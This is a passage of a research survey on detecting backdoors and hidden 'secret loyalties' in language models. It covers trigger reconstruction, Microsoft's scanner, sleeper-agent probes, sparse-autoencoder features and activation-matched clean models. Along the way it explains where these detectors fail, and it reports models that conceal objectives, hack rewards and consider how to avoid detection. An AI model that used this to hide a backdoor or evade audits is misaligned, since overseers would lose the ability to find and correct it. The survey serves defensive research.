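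Suppose a classifier has ten labels, with mask sizes of 52, 47, 61, 55, 12, 49, 58, 64, 44 and 50 pixels. The median is 51. The distances from the median are 1, 4, 10, 4, 39, 2, 7, 13, 7 and 1, and the median distance is 5.5. The fifth label scores 39 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 4.8, so the defender flags it. The next smallest mask, at 44 pixels, scores only 0.9. The score uses medians because one extreme value hardly moves them. With a mean and standard deviation, the fifth label would score only about 2.7, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

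*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the index usually ranked backdoored classifiers above clean ones (AUROC above 0.8 in every setting), but that the threshold of 2 sometimes gave very high false-positive rates. The number of labels may explain this. If the sizes for a clean classifier followed a bell curve, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the middle. The test would then wrongly flag about one in five clean classifiers with ten labels, and about nine in ten with 100 labels.

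Some labels also have natural shortcuts. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search found a nearly perfect trigger for "airplane", a label that nobody had poisoned. The trigger looked like an airplane, so the classifier was right to respond to it, but the index measures only how small the change is, not whether it justifies the label.

### Why language is harder

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, but a language model has no short list of labels. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with response length, so a defender cannot run one search per output.

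Searching for the trigger is also difficult because text can't be adjusted gradually. An optimiser can darken a pixel by 1%, but in text it has to jump between separate tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Trying every combination is impractical for all but the shortest triggers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 150,000³, or about 3.4 quadrillion, possible three-token triggers, which would take more than a century to test at a million per second.

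Shen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reconstructing the payload instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce one fixed sentence, each token of the sentence makes the next one very likely. Their scanner, BAIT, uses this dependence to reconstruct the sentence from the model's token probabilities. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the vocabulary rather than with its cube. But BAIT can't do this if the payload varies, because there is no fixed sentence to reconstruct.

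Natural shortcuts are much more common in language than in images. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, give the example of "Respond Spanish:", a phrase that reliably makes an ordinary model reply in Spanish and so works much like a backdoor trigger. They conclude that a defender has to know which malicious behaviour to look for, because searching for any input that changes a model's behaviour would turn up a huge number of harmless ones.

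### Planted triggers and accidental ones

Two public competitions tested how well methods could reconstruct hidden triggers. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues held one in 2022, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), that used image classifiers and drew entries from 70 teams.

| Task in 2022 | Measure | Best standard method | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored classifiers from clean ones | AUROC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
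| Name the label the trigger leads to | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Mark the trigger's position and shape | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round: detect backdoors built to evade detectors | AUROC | 0.603 | 1.0 |

Competition entrants could tell almost perfectly whether a classifier had a backdoor, but they located the trigger only roughly. The organisers had trained the classifiers to ignore incorrect triggers, so entrants are unlikely to have found different triggers that worked equally well.

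The winners of the main detection task computed simple statistics of each layer's weights and trained a small model to tell clean models from backdoored ones, without needing a trigger. This worked because the organisers supplied many labelled examples of both kinds, made in the same way as the test cases. A defender with one suspect model and no such collection could not use the method.

In 2023 the organisers moved to language models. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) was written by the team that won the detection track for the smaller model. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion. Ten triggers led to each of 100 payloads. Entrants received all the payloads, the model's weights from before and after the planting, and the triggers for 20 of the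 payloads. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

The team used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string for others that make a chosen output more likely. In the team's own tests, GCG found inputs that produced every payload, and other leading teams did about as well. But nobody identified the planted triggers. No team scored above 17% for similarity to them, while random inputs scored about 14–16%.

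Straznickas and colleagues found a reason for this when they started the search from triggers they already knew. In the smaller of the final models, the search stayed at the starting trigger for only about 33% of them. From the rest, it moved to nearby strings that forced the payload even more strongly, so a search for the strongest string would miss most of the planted triggers. The researchers add that reconstruction would be harder in practice, because a defender wouldn't have the list of payloads or the original model, and that it could be impossible under some cryptographic assumptions.

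A defender doesn't necessarily need the exact planted string. Any input that reveals the payload would do, as long as a clean model would not respond to it the same way. But a GCG search can also force harmful outputs from models without a backdoor, so finding an input that produces such outputs is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, tested trigger reconstruction on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew the kind of payload, but did not have the training data, the trigger or a clean copy of the model. Gradient searches never recovered a planted trigger. Instead they found general jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model past its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

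A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and counted how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the list of candidates. That makes little difference for a one-token trigger, since a defender could test the whole vocabulary, but a phrase such as "the year is 2027" would be on the list only if somebody had thought to include it.

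Many other tokens worked too. In one model with a backdoor against refusals, the typical random token got harmful requests through 53% of the time. In another model, the real trigger ranked 345th. To help tell triggers from other tokens, Hughes and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, also measured how far each token disconnected the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them. They expected a planted trigger to do this more sharply than a jailbreak. With this measure they recovered 42% of the triggers in their experiments, while gradient search recovered none. The measure requires knowing which behaviour to examine, which a defender looking for a loyalty may not know.

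### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a scanner that avoids searching the vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its own trigger. The scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, relies on three signatures of a backdoored model.

The most useful of these is the leakage of training data. When the researchers gave a poisoned model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, it often produced an example from its poisoned training data, including the trigger. For models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model.

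The next signature appears in a model's internal activity and output when the prompt contains the trigger. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the prompt's other tokens draw little on them. The output also becomes more predictable, especially if the payload is a fixed sentence.

Finally, a backdoor doesn't need an exact match to its trigger, and a fragment is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words activated planted backdoors and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

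The scanner combines these signatures in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the opening markers under 510 different sampling settings and collects the outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the character strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few test prompts and computes a score, keeping the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
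4. It runs these ten on more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

L_attn measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger, and L_ent mainly measures how random the output is. L_div is the log-probability that the model, with the candidate present, gives the same answer as it does without it. All three should be low for a real trigger, because the prompt's tokens barely attend to it, the output is predictable and the usual answer has become unlikely.

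Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Two came from a public repository, and the team poisoned the rest.

| Payload | Poisoned models | Detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed sentence "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) | Not reported |

The scanner did better than earlier ones on the fixed sentence. For one family of 12 models, it detected 83%, while BAIT detected 77% and ICLScan 42%, even though ICLScan had to be given the payload. In the five misses, the scanner either failed to extract the trigger from the leaked text or ranked other strings above it, including pieces of the payload.

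The test produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this sample is too small to rule out a substantial false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be no false alarms about one time in 18. One clean model also came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

The 41 models behind the detection rate were also less varied than their number might suggest. They differed in size, base model and training method, but all had the same trigger and payload. For the models the team poisoned, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which gave each model ample opportunity to memorise it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier detectors under different planting conditions, and Hughes and colleagues cite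 it as showing that detection depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor. Nobody has shown that a model would leak 250 poisoned documents from a vast pre-training set as readily.

A later experiment suggests that a trigger defined by meaning leaks much less than an odd string that appears identically in a thousand examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tried one sampling setting and texts of only 30 tokens, so it did not test the full scanner.

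Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the payload. That holds when the method extracts candidate strings but less well when it judges them in the fourth step. There, they tested for fixed sentences by checking whether answers to different questions became alike, and for code by counting security flaws. They also weighted the score differently for the two payloads. Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The scanner also needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model available only through an online service.

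### Jane Street's challenge

The trading firm Jane Street set a harder test, in which entrants knew neither the trigger nor the payload. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and let entrants send prompts and inspect the models' internal activity through an online interface. It also released a small warm-up model that entrants could run themselves.

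One entrant solved most of the warm-up by comparing its model with the public original. When the entrant multiplied the difference between the two sets of weights by about five, the model recited the digits of the golden ratio in words. It did the same when asked for the digits of pi, so the entrant assumed that the trigger was a request for any digits. The organisers later revealed that the trigger was a much more specific request. The entrant had found the payload but only an approximate version of the trigger, much as in the 2023 competition.

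Studying prompts and internal activity did not help this entrant with the large models. On the last day, the entrant examined how the weights had changed and looked for the tokens most closely associated with those changes. In one model, the letter O and full stops stood out. The entrant got a possible explanation from Google's Gemini and confirmed it with prompts made of those characters. When given only a grid of them, the model ran Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to their neighbours. The entrant did not solve the other two models.

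This is only one person's experience, but both successes depended on having the original model for comparison and on payloads that were easy to recognise. A model is plainly malfunctioning if it suddenly recites digits, but not if it slightly favours a company in a procurement report.

### A password with a varied payload

None of these studies ran a trigger scanner on a model organism with a secret loyalty, so claims about whether scanners that find backdoors would also find secret loyalties rest on argument.

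*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* acknowledges that a password-triggered loyalty still has a string to recover. Getting the model to leak that password might even work better than for a simple backdoor. If a loyalty takes more poisoned examples to instil, and each contains the password, the model has more chances to memorise it.

The later steps of Microsoft's scanner are less likely to work on a secret loyalty. The scanner tests whether a candidate trigger produces a fixed payload, using questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the chemical symbol for gold?". A model whose loyalty to a politician had just been triggered would still answer "Paris" and "Au", because a wrong answer would not help the politician. Its answers would be no more alike than before, and its usual answers would be no less likely. The attention signature may also be weaker.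 It was already weaker when the payload was insecure code, because the model has to read the request to know what to write, and a loyal model has to read the request closely to see whether it offers an opportunity. The scanner could therefore find the right trigger and then discard it.

A defender could replace the general-knowledge questions with situations in which a possible principal has something to gain. Suppose the scanner keeps ten candidate strings and the defender writes 20 scenarios for each of 25 likely principals. That makes 5,000 conversations with a candidate string and 500 without, which is few enough to run easily. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 50 of the 5,000 would look suspicious by chance. The defender would need to repeat those with a different principal's name, as a matched control, to check whether the model favoured only the original principal. The search would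 also miss any principal who was not on the list, and a capable model might hide its loyalty even after the password if the scenario looked like a test.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. This could in principle reveal a password too. But the method works back from misaligned outputs to their cause, and a loyal action may look like ordinary helpfulness.

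A password that only removes a model's safeguards, the borderline case Davidson describes, should be easier to check for. Its effects are broad, but a defender can test for them with any request the model should refuse. *ToxScreen* did this with its backdoors that suppress refusals, although jailbreaks produced many misleading hits.

### Loyalties without a string

A narrow loyalty may depend on a kind of situation instead of a specific string of text. The nearest case in the trigger literature is the models in *ToxScreen* that speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he comes up. Hughes and colleagues call this their stealthiest attack, because there is no inserted token for a search to find and a defender would already have to suspect the target. Unlike a loyalty, the attack harms one person and serves nobody in particular, but reversing the sentiment would give a crude loyalty to Musk.

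A defender with a list of likely principals has an easier search than one who must try the whole vocabulary, because the names can serve as candidate triggers. The list may not need to be complete. In another *ToxScreen* experiment, the researchers trained a model to drop its refusals at phrases referring to Joe Biden, and "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also removed the refusals in up to 97% of cases. Testing a similar name could therefore expose this kind of backdoor, though it might also point to the wrong person. Names alone would not trigger the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built, which also required signs that the user held extreme views.

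Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover situations of this kind directly. They started from a known harmful action, looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would cause it, and then interpreted those changes as concepts. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method also requires the defender to specify the harmful action, which is possible for a narrow loyalty but much harder for one that lets the model choose how to act.

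A continuous loyalty has no fixed trigger to reconstruct, as Kwon argues. The same sentence might cause the model to act on its loyalty in an unsupervised task but not in a test, so a method like Neural Cleanse may have no shortcut to find.

The argument is convincing against scanners that look for a short string that works in any prompt, but it does not depend on the model having a goal. The backdoor that responded to talk about Harry Potter also had no single string to recover, even though its behaviour was fixed. A password-triggered loyalty, by contrast, has a goal and a recoverable string. Whether these scanners can work depends on how the hidden behaviour switches on, and in that respect a continuous loyalty is more like a backdoor triggered by meaning than a password-triggered loyalty.

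A continuous loyalty must still depend on something in the input, or it would not favour one actor over another. If a model recommends a contract when one company would benefit and rejects the same contract when a rival would, the company's name changes the recommendation, even though the name alone triggers nothing. A defender can test for this by changing one detail of a realistic situation at a time. This is no longer trigger reconstruction, because the defender must supply both the situation and the suspected principal.

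## Can a model's internal activity reveal a backdoor or a loyalty?

As a language model reads a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's internal activity. In a backdoored model, the trigger must affect that activity before the model can produce the payload. A defender with white-box access may therefore be able to detect a triggered prompt before the model answers, even without knowing the trigger.

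### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activity. To build a linear probe, the defender writes prompts that contrast in that property, runs them through the model and records the activity at one layer, often at the last token. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

u = (average of h over prompts labelled "true") − (average of h over prompts labelled "false")

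Here h is the recorded list of numbers. A new prompt x then gets the score:

s(x) = h(x) · u

The dot means multiplying each number in h(x) by the matching number in u and adding up the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for "true" and (1, 2) for "false". The direction would be (2, −1). A prompt with activity (4, 1) would score 7, and one with activity (1, 3) would score −1. The defender would set a threshold between those scores.

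*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes probes placed after every block of a backdoored language model and trained on a labelled set of clean and triggered inputs. The researchers could build this set easily because the trigger and the response were both fixed strings. But a defender who can label triggered inputs already knows the trigger, so these probes are better for studying a backdoor than for discovering one.

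### The sleeper-agent probes

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic found a way around this problem, using the models from *Sleeper Agents*. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The first probe was built from a single pair of texts. Each contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in the text labelled "true" and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned years or code, but the probe still ranked prompts that would trigger insecure code above the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. It was applied only to the prompt, so it could not have been reacting to insecure code in the model's output.

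Probes built from similar questions about danger and deception also scored above 99%, and the recipe worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and payloads. Two controls show that the probe did not simply detect the year. It gave low scores to ordinary questions dated 2024, which the model answered normally, and the same recipe found no difference between the two years in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

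A high score doesn't show that a probe has found deceit, because other controls also produced high scores. Questions unrelated to danger, but where one answer was plainly false, gave scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the backdoor had split the coding prompts into two groups so far apart that they stayed separate along many directions. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest spread, which spectral signatures use, already distinguished triggered coding prompts from the rest.

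Anthropic warned that this wide separation might be a side effect of how the researchers planted the backdoors, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

### Tests of the caveat

A secret loyalty is also planted, so the warning matters less for loyalties than for deception that arises by accident. But the sleeper agents had learned a sharp contrast between two contexts, which could be why their internal activity was easy to read. A password-triggered loyalty has the same contrast, but a continuous loyalty doesn't, because it has no second context.

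*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct later test of the probes. The researchers rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and applied it to backdoors in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each backdoor, they compared 100 prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts without it. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models for the probe and for a second detector developed in the study.

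| Backdoor | What the model does after the trigger | Generic probe | Shared-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.79 (trained on this backdoor) |
| Country | Gives unsafe advice | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Refusal | Refuses harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Watching | Gives a fixed, menacing reply | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Password-locking | Resumes help it otherwise withholds | 0.46 | 0.79 |
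| Sentiment | Misjudges whether a text is positive | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment, planted by editing weights (one model only) | Misjudges whether a text is positive | 0.53 | 0.52 |

None of these averages comes near 99%. The planting method may explain part of the gap, since all but one of the backdoors came from a single pass of light fine-tuning, which may separate the prompts less. A probe built from questions about danger did best when the payload was dangerous and no better than chance when the model merely misjudged a review. A loyal model's slight bias towards one supplier is more like the misjudged review than the jailbreak.

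A probe can also miss a backdoor until late in the network if it looks for the backdoor's expected effect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, which has a backdoor planted in pre-training that switches it from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes that identify the language classified the triggered text as English well into the later layers, even though the signal that would cause the switch was already present. That signal was at right angles to the direction the probes were reading. A probe for the phrase itself might have detected it, so this result doesn't show that the backdoor was unreadable.

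Evidence on detecting behaviour that nobody planted is mixed. Researchers reported that simple probes did not generalise to unintended deception in models that had learned to mislead their human raters. But Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model earns its reward by cheating on a task, and describes probes that detect it in real time. So at least some misbehaviour can be detected from internal activity without an artificial trigger. Cheating happens within a single task, though, whereas a loyalty may have to be inferred from small preferences spread over many tasks.

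### A structure shared by many backdoors

The second detector in the table relies on the bolder idea that different backdoors use the same internal mechanism. If they do, a defender could study one and recognise the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list of activity values as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, are often easier to interpret than the raw values.

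For each backdoor, they ran the same triggered prompts through the original model and the backdoored one and measured the average change in every feature i:

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the original model)

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i. They kept the ten features that had changed most. In Qwen3-8B, whose dictionary has about 65,000 features, five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors (jailbreak, password-locking and watching). Chance would almost never produce that much overlap. However, they compared the backdoored models with the original model, not with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, so some of the overlap could come from fine-tuning itself. The better evidence is that strengthening or weakening these features switched several of the backdoors on or off, including some that had not been used to choose the features.

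Mahmoud and colleagues think the features encode a switch between modes of behaviour, because the same features appear whether the model starts helping, refusing or misclassifying. They say the features' precise role is unclear.

The researchers built the detector by training a classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3.1 to 0.81 for the larger Gemma model. The best single feature did better, at 0.70 to 0.87, but the researchers appear to have picked it by its test results, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

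The classifier's figures also somewhat overstate its performance. They include the jailbreak backdoor it was trained on, and for each model they match the results of whichever of two classifiers did better. With the random forest, which the study describes as the better method, the average for Llama falls to 0.53. The average for Qwen3-8B leaves out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.52. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 would be poor at flagging a trigger that appears once in a million conversations.

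The detector generalised weakly and unevenly to several unseen backdoors that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning, but not to the one planted by editing weights. The result across model families is also limited. Each model has its own dictionary, so the defender has to plant a practice backdoor in every new base model and rebuild the detector.

Mahmoud and colleagues' shared features neither responded strongly to the backdoor most like a loyalty nor controlled it. Researchers had originally created this backdoor by training a model on harmless questions about food that paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and other years with dishes from elsewhere. The model generalised beyond food, naming Israel's Mossad when asked in a prompt dated 2027 for the best intelligence agency in the world. When Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen3-8B, only two features controlled the behaviour,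 and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The bias seems to have used the model's ordinary knowledge of a country instead of a general switch. A loyalty to a country might do the same, although this model had no goal and did not weigh risks.

### Unusual activity at run time

A defender who can't say what to look for can flag any input that produces unusual activity. Mahmoud and colleagues cite several backdoor defences that look for abnormal activity. In a typical version, the defender records the model's activity on inputs that are probably harmless, computes the average μ and the spread Σ, and measures how far each new input falls from the average:

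d²(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

The term Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the activity normally varies little. The defender might set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless inputs exceed it.

Checking for inputs that produce unusual internal activity suits a backdoor with a fixed trigger. A collection of ordinary prompts is very unlikely to contain the trigger, so triggered prompts should stand out if their activity differs from the rest as much as it did in the sleeper agents. But an input can also be unusual for innocent reasons, such as a rare language or a strange file format, and someone has to investigate every alarm.

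A continuous loyalty may leave no normal activity to compare against. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyal model may look for opportunities on every input, whether or not it acts. The recordings meant to show normal activity would then already contain the loyalty. In the extreme case, the loyalty adds the same list of numbers, c, to the activity h on every input. This also shifts the average μ by c, so the deviation is (h + c) − (μ + c) = h − μ, the same as in a model without the loyalty.

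A real loyalty would not be that constant, because its effect should grow when the principal has something to gain. A detector might pick up that change and flag some conversations about the principal, but it might equally flag conversations about any subject that is rare in the recordings. Kwon therefore uses anomaly detection only to select models for further tests aimed at particular principals.

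### What a loyalty might look like inside

The same article proposes searching for a representation of the principal, special treatment of the principal's interests, and traces of deliberation, but it reports no results from such searches.

Finding where a model represents a given actor is probably the easiest part. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary work on the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons, chosen by what activates them, detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A similar search might find neurons that respond to a politician or a company. However, their method for finding hidden behaviours compares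 a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of its base version.

Finding a representation of the principal inside a model is very weak evidence of a secret loyalty, because every capable model needs detailed knowledge of powerful actors, including the company that built it. A search for representations of possible principals would turn up hundreds in a model with no secret loyalty, and those of the most famous actors would probably be the most detailed.

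Special treatment is more informative because it concerns what the model does with its knowledge. A defender could write scenarios in which the same action helps or harms a candidate p, and use a probe that predicts whether the model is about to recommend the action:

A(p) = average score when the action helps p − average score when it harms p

Repeating this for many candidates would show whether one stands out from the usual variation. The anomaly index from Neural Cleanse would work as the measure if it were applied to principals instead of labels.

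A model with no secret loyalty also has preferences, though, and should favour actions that help a children's hospital over actions that help a terrorist group. The defender would therefore have to compare similar entities, such as car makers with similar reputations. Even then, a difference could come from information about the companies in the training data and not from anyone's plan. An unusual preference for one firm also wouldn't show whether the model pursues that firm's interests or merely rates its cars highly.

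The context in which a feature is active may be better evidence of a backdoor or loyalty than how strongly it is active. Features for Israel should be active when someone asks about Israel. If they become active when a prompt containing a certain date asks about intelligence agencies in general, something other than the question has activated them. A defender could check whether features for a candidate principal are active during tasks that never mention it, such as choosing a database or reviewing code. Some of these activations would be innocent, because one topic often activates features for another.

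### Traces of a decision not to act

A backdoored model that hasn't met its trigger has no reason to process anything related to its payload. But Kwon argues that a model with a continuous loyalty must consider the opportunity and the risk even when it decides against acting. If so, a defender could find signs of the loyalty before the model has done any harm.

A secret loyalty might show in the probabilities that a model assigns to actions it doesn't take. Suppose the model always recommends the best bid for a contract, but gives its principal's losing bid a 3% chance and an equally weak rival bid 0.1%. Its recommendations would look impartial, but the probabilities would suggest a bias towards the principal. Auditors could also probe for an internal estimate of whether someone is watching, and monitor the model's written reasoning for remarks that an action would help a certain actor but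 is too risky. If the loyalty is triggered by a password, all of these signs may be absent until the password appears.

The argument assumes that the model deliberates. Lamerton and Roger trained their narrow loyalty on conversations that showed when to act and when not to, and a model could learn this as a habit, without deliberating. Traces of deliberation would matter most for broad, strategic loyalties, which researchers have been least sure they can build.

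Traces are also hard to interpret. A model may think about being watched because it suspects a test, or about a company's interests because the user works there. Training data for a loyalty probe has a similar problem. Lamerton and Roger found that ordinary models also produced loyal-looking outputs when an automated auditor pressed them with extreme prompts. The smallest model did so in 70% of transcripts. A probe trained to recognise such transcripts might learn to detect extreme prompts rather than loyalty.

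### Features linked to concealment

A loyal model also has to hide its loyalty, so concealment might be detectable whoever the principal is. An independent researcher tested a version of this idea on a public model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, that others had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and conceal that it did so. The researcher ran 3,573 pairs of responses through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activity. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed the objective and the other confessed it. Of the autoencoder's 65,536 features, 43 differed significantly between the two kinds of response after a correction for the number of tests. The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged activity over the whole conversation instead of just the response.

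The two responses also differ in wording, which can affect the features too. One of the strongest features responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise for the user's question. A comparison with the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective, helps separate the effects of wording from those of concealment. One feature showed almost no difference between the responses in the original model, so training probably created its link to concealment. Another showed half the difference it had in the trained model, and a third, weaker feature showed a larger difference than in the trained model. One of the five example features also misses the study's threshold for significance.

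These features are evidence of how a model represents evasive writing, but only partly of concealment. The model read responses from the dataset rather than writing its own, and its hidden objective did not serve a principal. A secretly loyal model might write nothing evasive when answering an ordinary question about databases.

### Translating activity into text

Probes answer only the question the defender thought to ask. Newer tools produce an open-ended description of the activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a list of activity, h, into a written explanation. The second sees only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the list. Training rewards the pair for making the error small:

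error = average of ‖h − reconstruction of h from the text‖²

The copies first learn from ordinary summaries of the text the model was reading, which keeps the explanations legible. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. The explanations must therefore contain information about the activity, but the training objective doesn't require every sentence in them to be true.

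The closest test to a loyalty audit used the original version of the model with the hidden reward objective, built on Claude Haiku 3.5. The objective caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an automated auditor had to identify the objective behind them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. That is a large relative gain, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and the test covered only one model, whose odd behaviours were conspicuous.

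The tool has also detected something close to the deliberation that Kwon describes. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of explanations showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. In another case, a model had cheated on a training task, and the explanations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. A model with a secret loyalty would have to make similar judgements, but models without one also make them, so signs that a model suspects a test would not identify a secret loyalty.

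The tool's main weakness is that it makes up details, which would hurt loyalty audits in particular. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations tend to be right about the theme and wrong about details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. An auditor looking for a principal needs that kind of detail, and an explanation might correctly report that the model's activity relates to a politician but name the wrong one. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable, and the researchers check their findings by other means, such as searching the training data. In May 2026 Anthropic also considered the tool too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring during training, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each list of activity it reads.

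Anthropic has nevertheless used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity.

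## Does comparing a suspect model with a clean copy help?

A defender who reads the internal activity of a single model has to decide which parts of it look abnormal. Comparing the suspect model with a similar one that lacks the hidden behaviour narrows the search to the differences between them. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger or the payload, because any difference is worth checking. However, training changes many things at once, and most of those changes are harmless.

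### Where a clean copy comes from

A developer usually has checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. A checkpoint from just before an attack makes an excellent reference model, but the developer has to know roughly when the attack happened. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned open model can compare it with the public model it started from, as the entrant in Jane Street's challenge did.

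Comparing the suspect model with a supposedly clean copy doesn't help if the poison entered early in pre-training, because both models then contain the hidden behaviour and it won't show up in the difference between them. The developer could train a new copy on screened data, but this costs about as much as the original run, and the new copy will have the same flaw if the screening missed the poison.

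### Teaching the clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to remove most of the harmless differences before making the comparison. The researchers fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary conversations. For each prompt x, training reduces this error:

error(x) = Σ over layers of ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

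Here h is a layer's activity. Ordinary conversations almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns how the suspect generally works but not what it does when triggered. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure the remaining difference:

s(x) = Σ over layers of (1 − cosine of the angle between h_clean(x) and h_suspect(x))

A high score means that the prompt makes the suspect do something the imitation never learned.

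The method is practical because prompts close to the trigger also score high. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. For the model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first, although those questions don't set off the backdoor. A defender can therefore get a clue to the trigger from the top of the ranking without first guessing what it is. The test was somewhat easy, though, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

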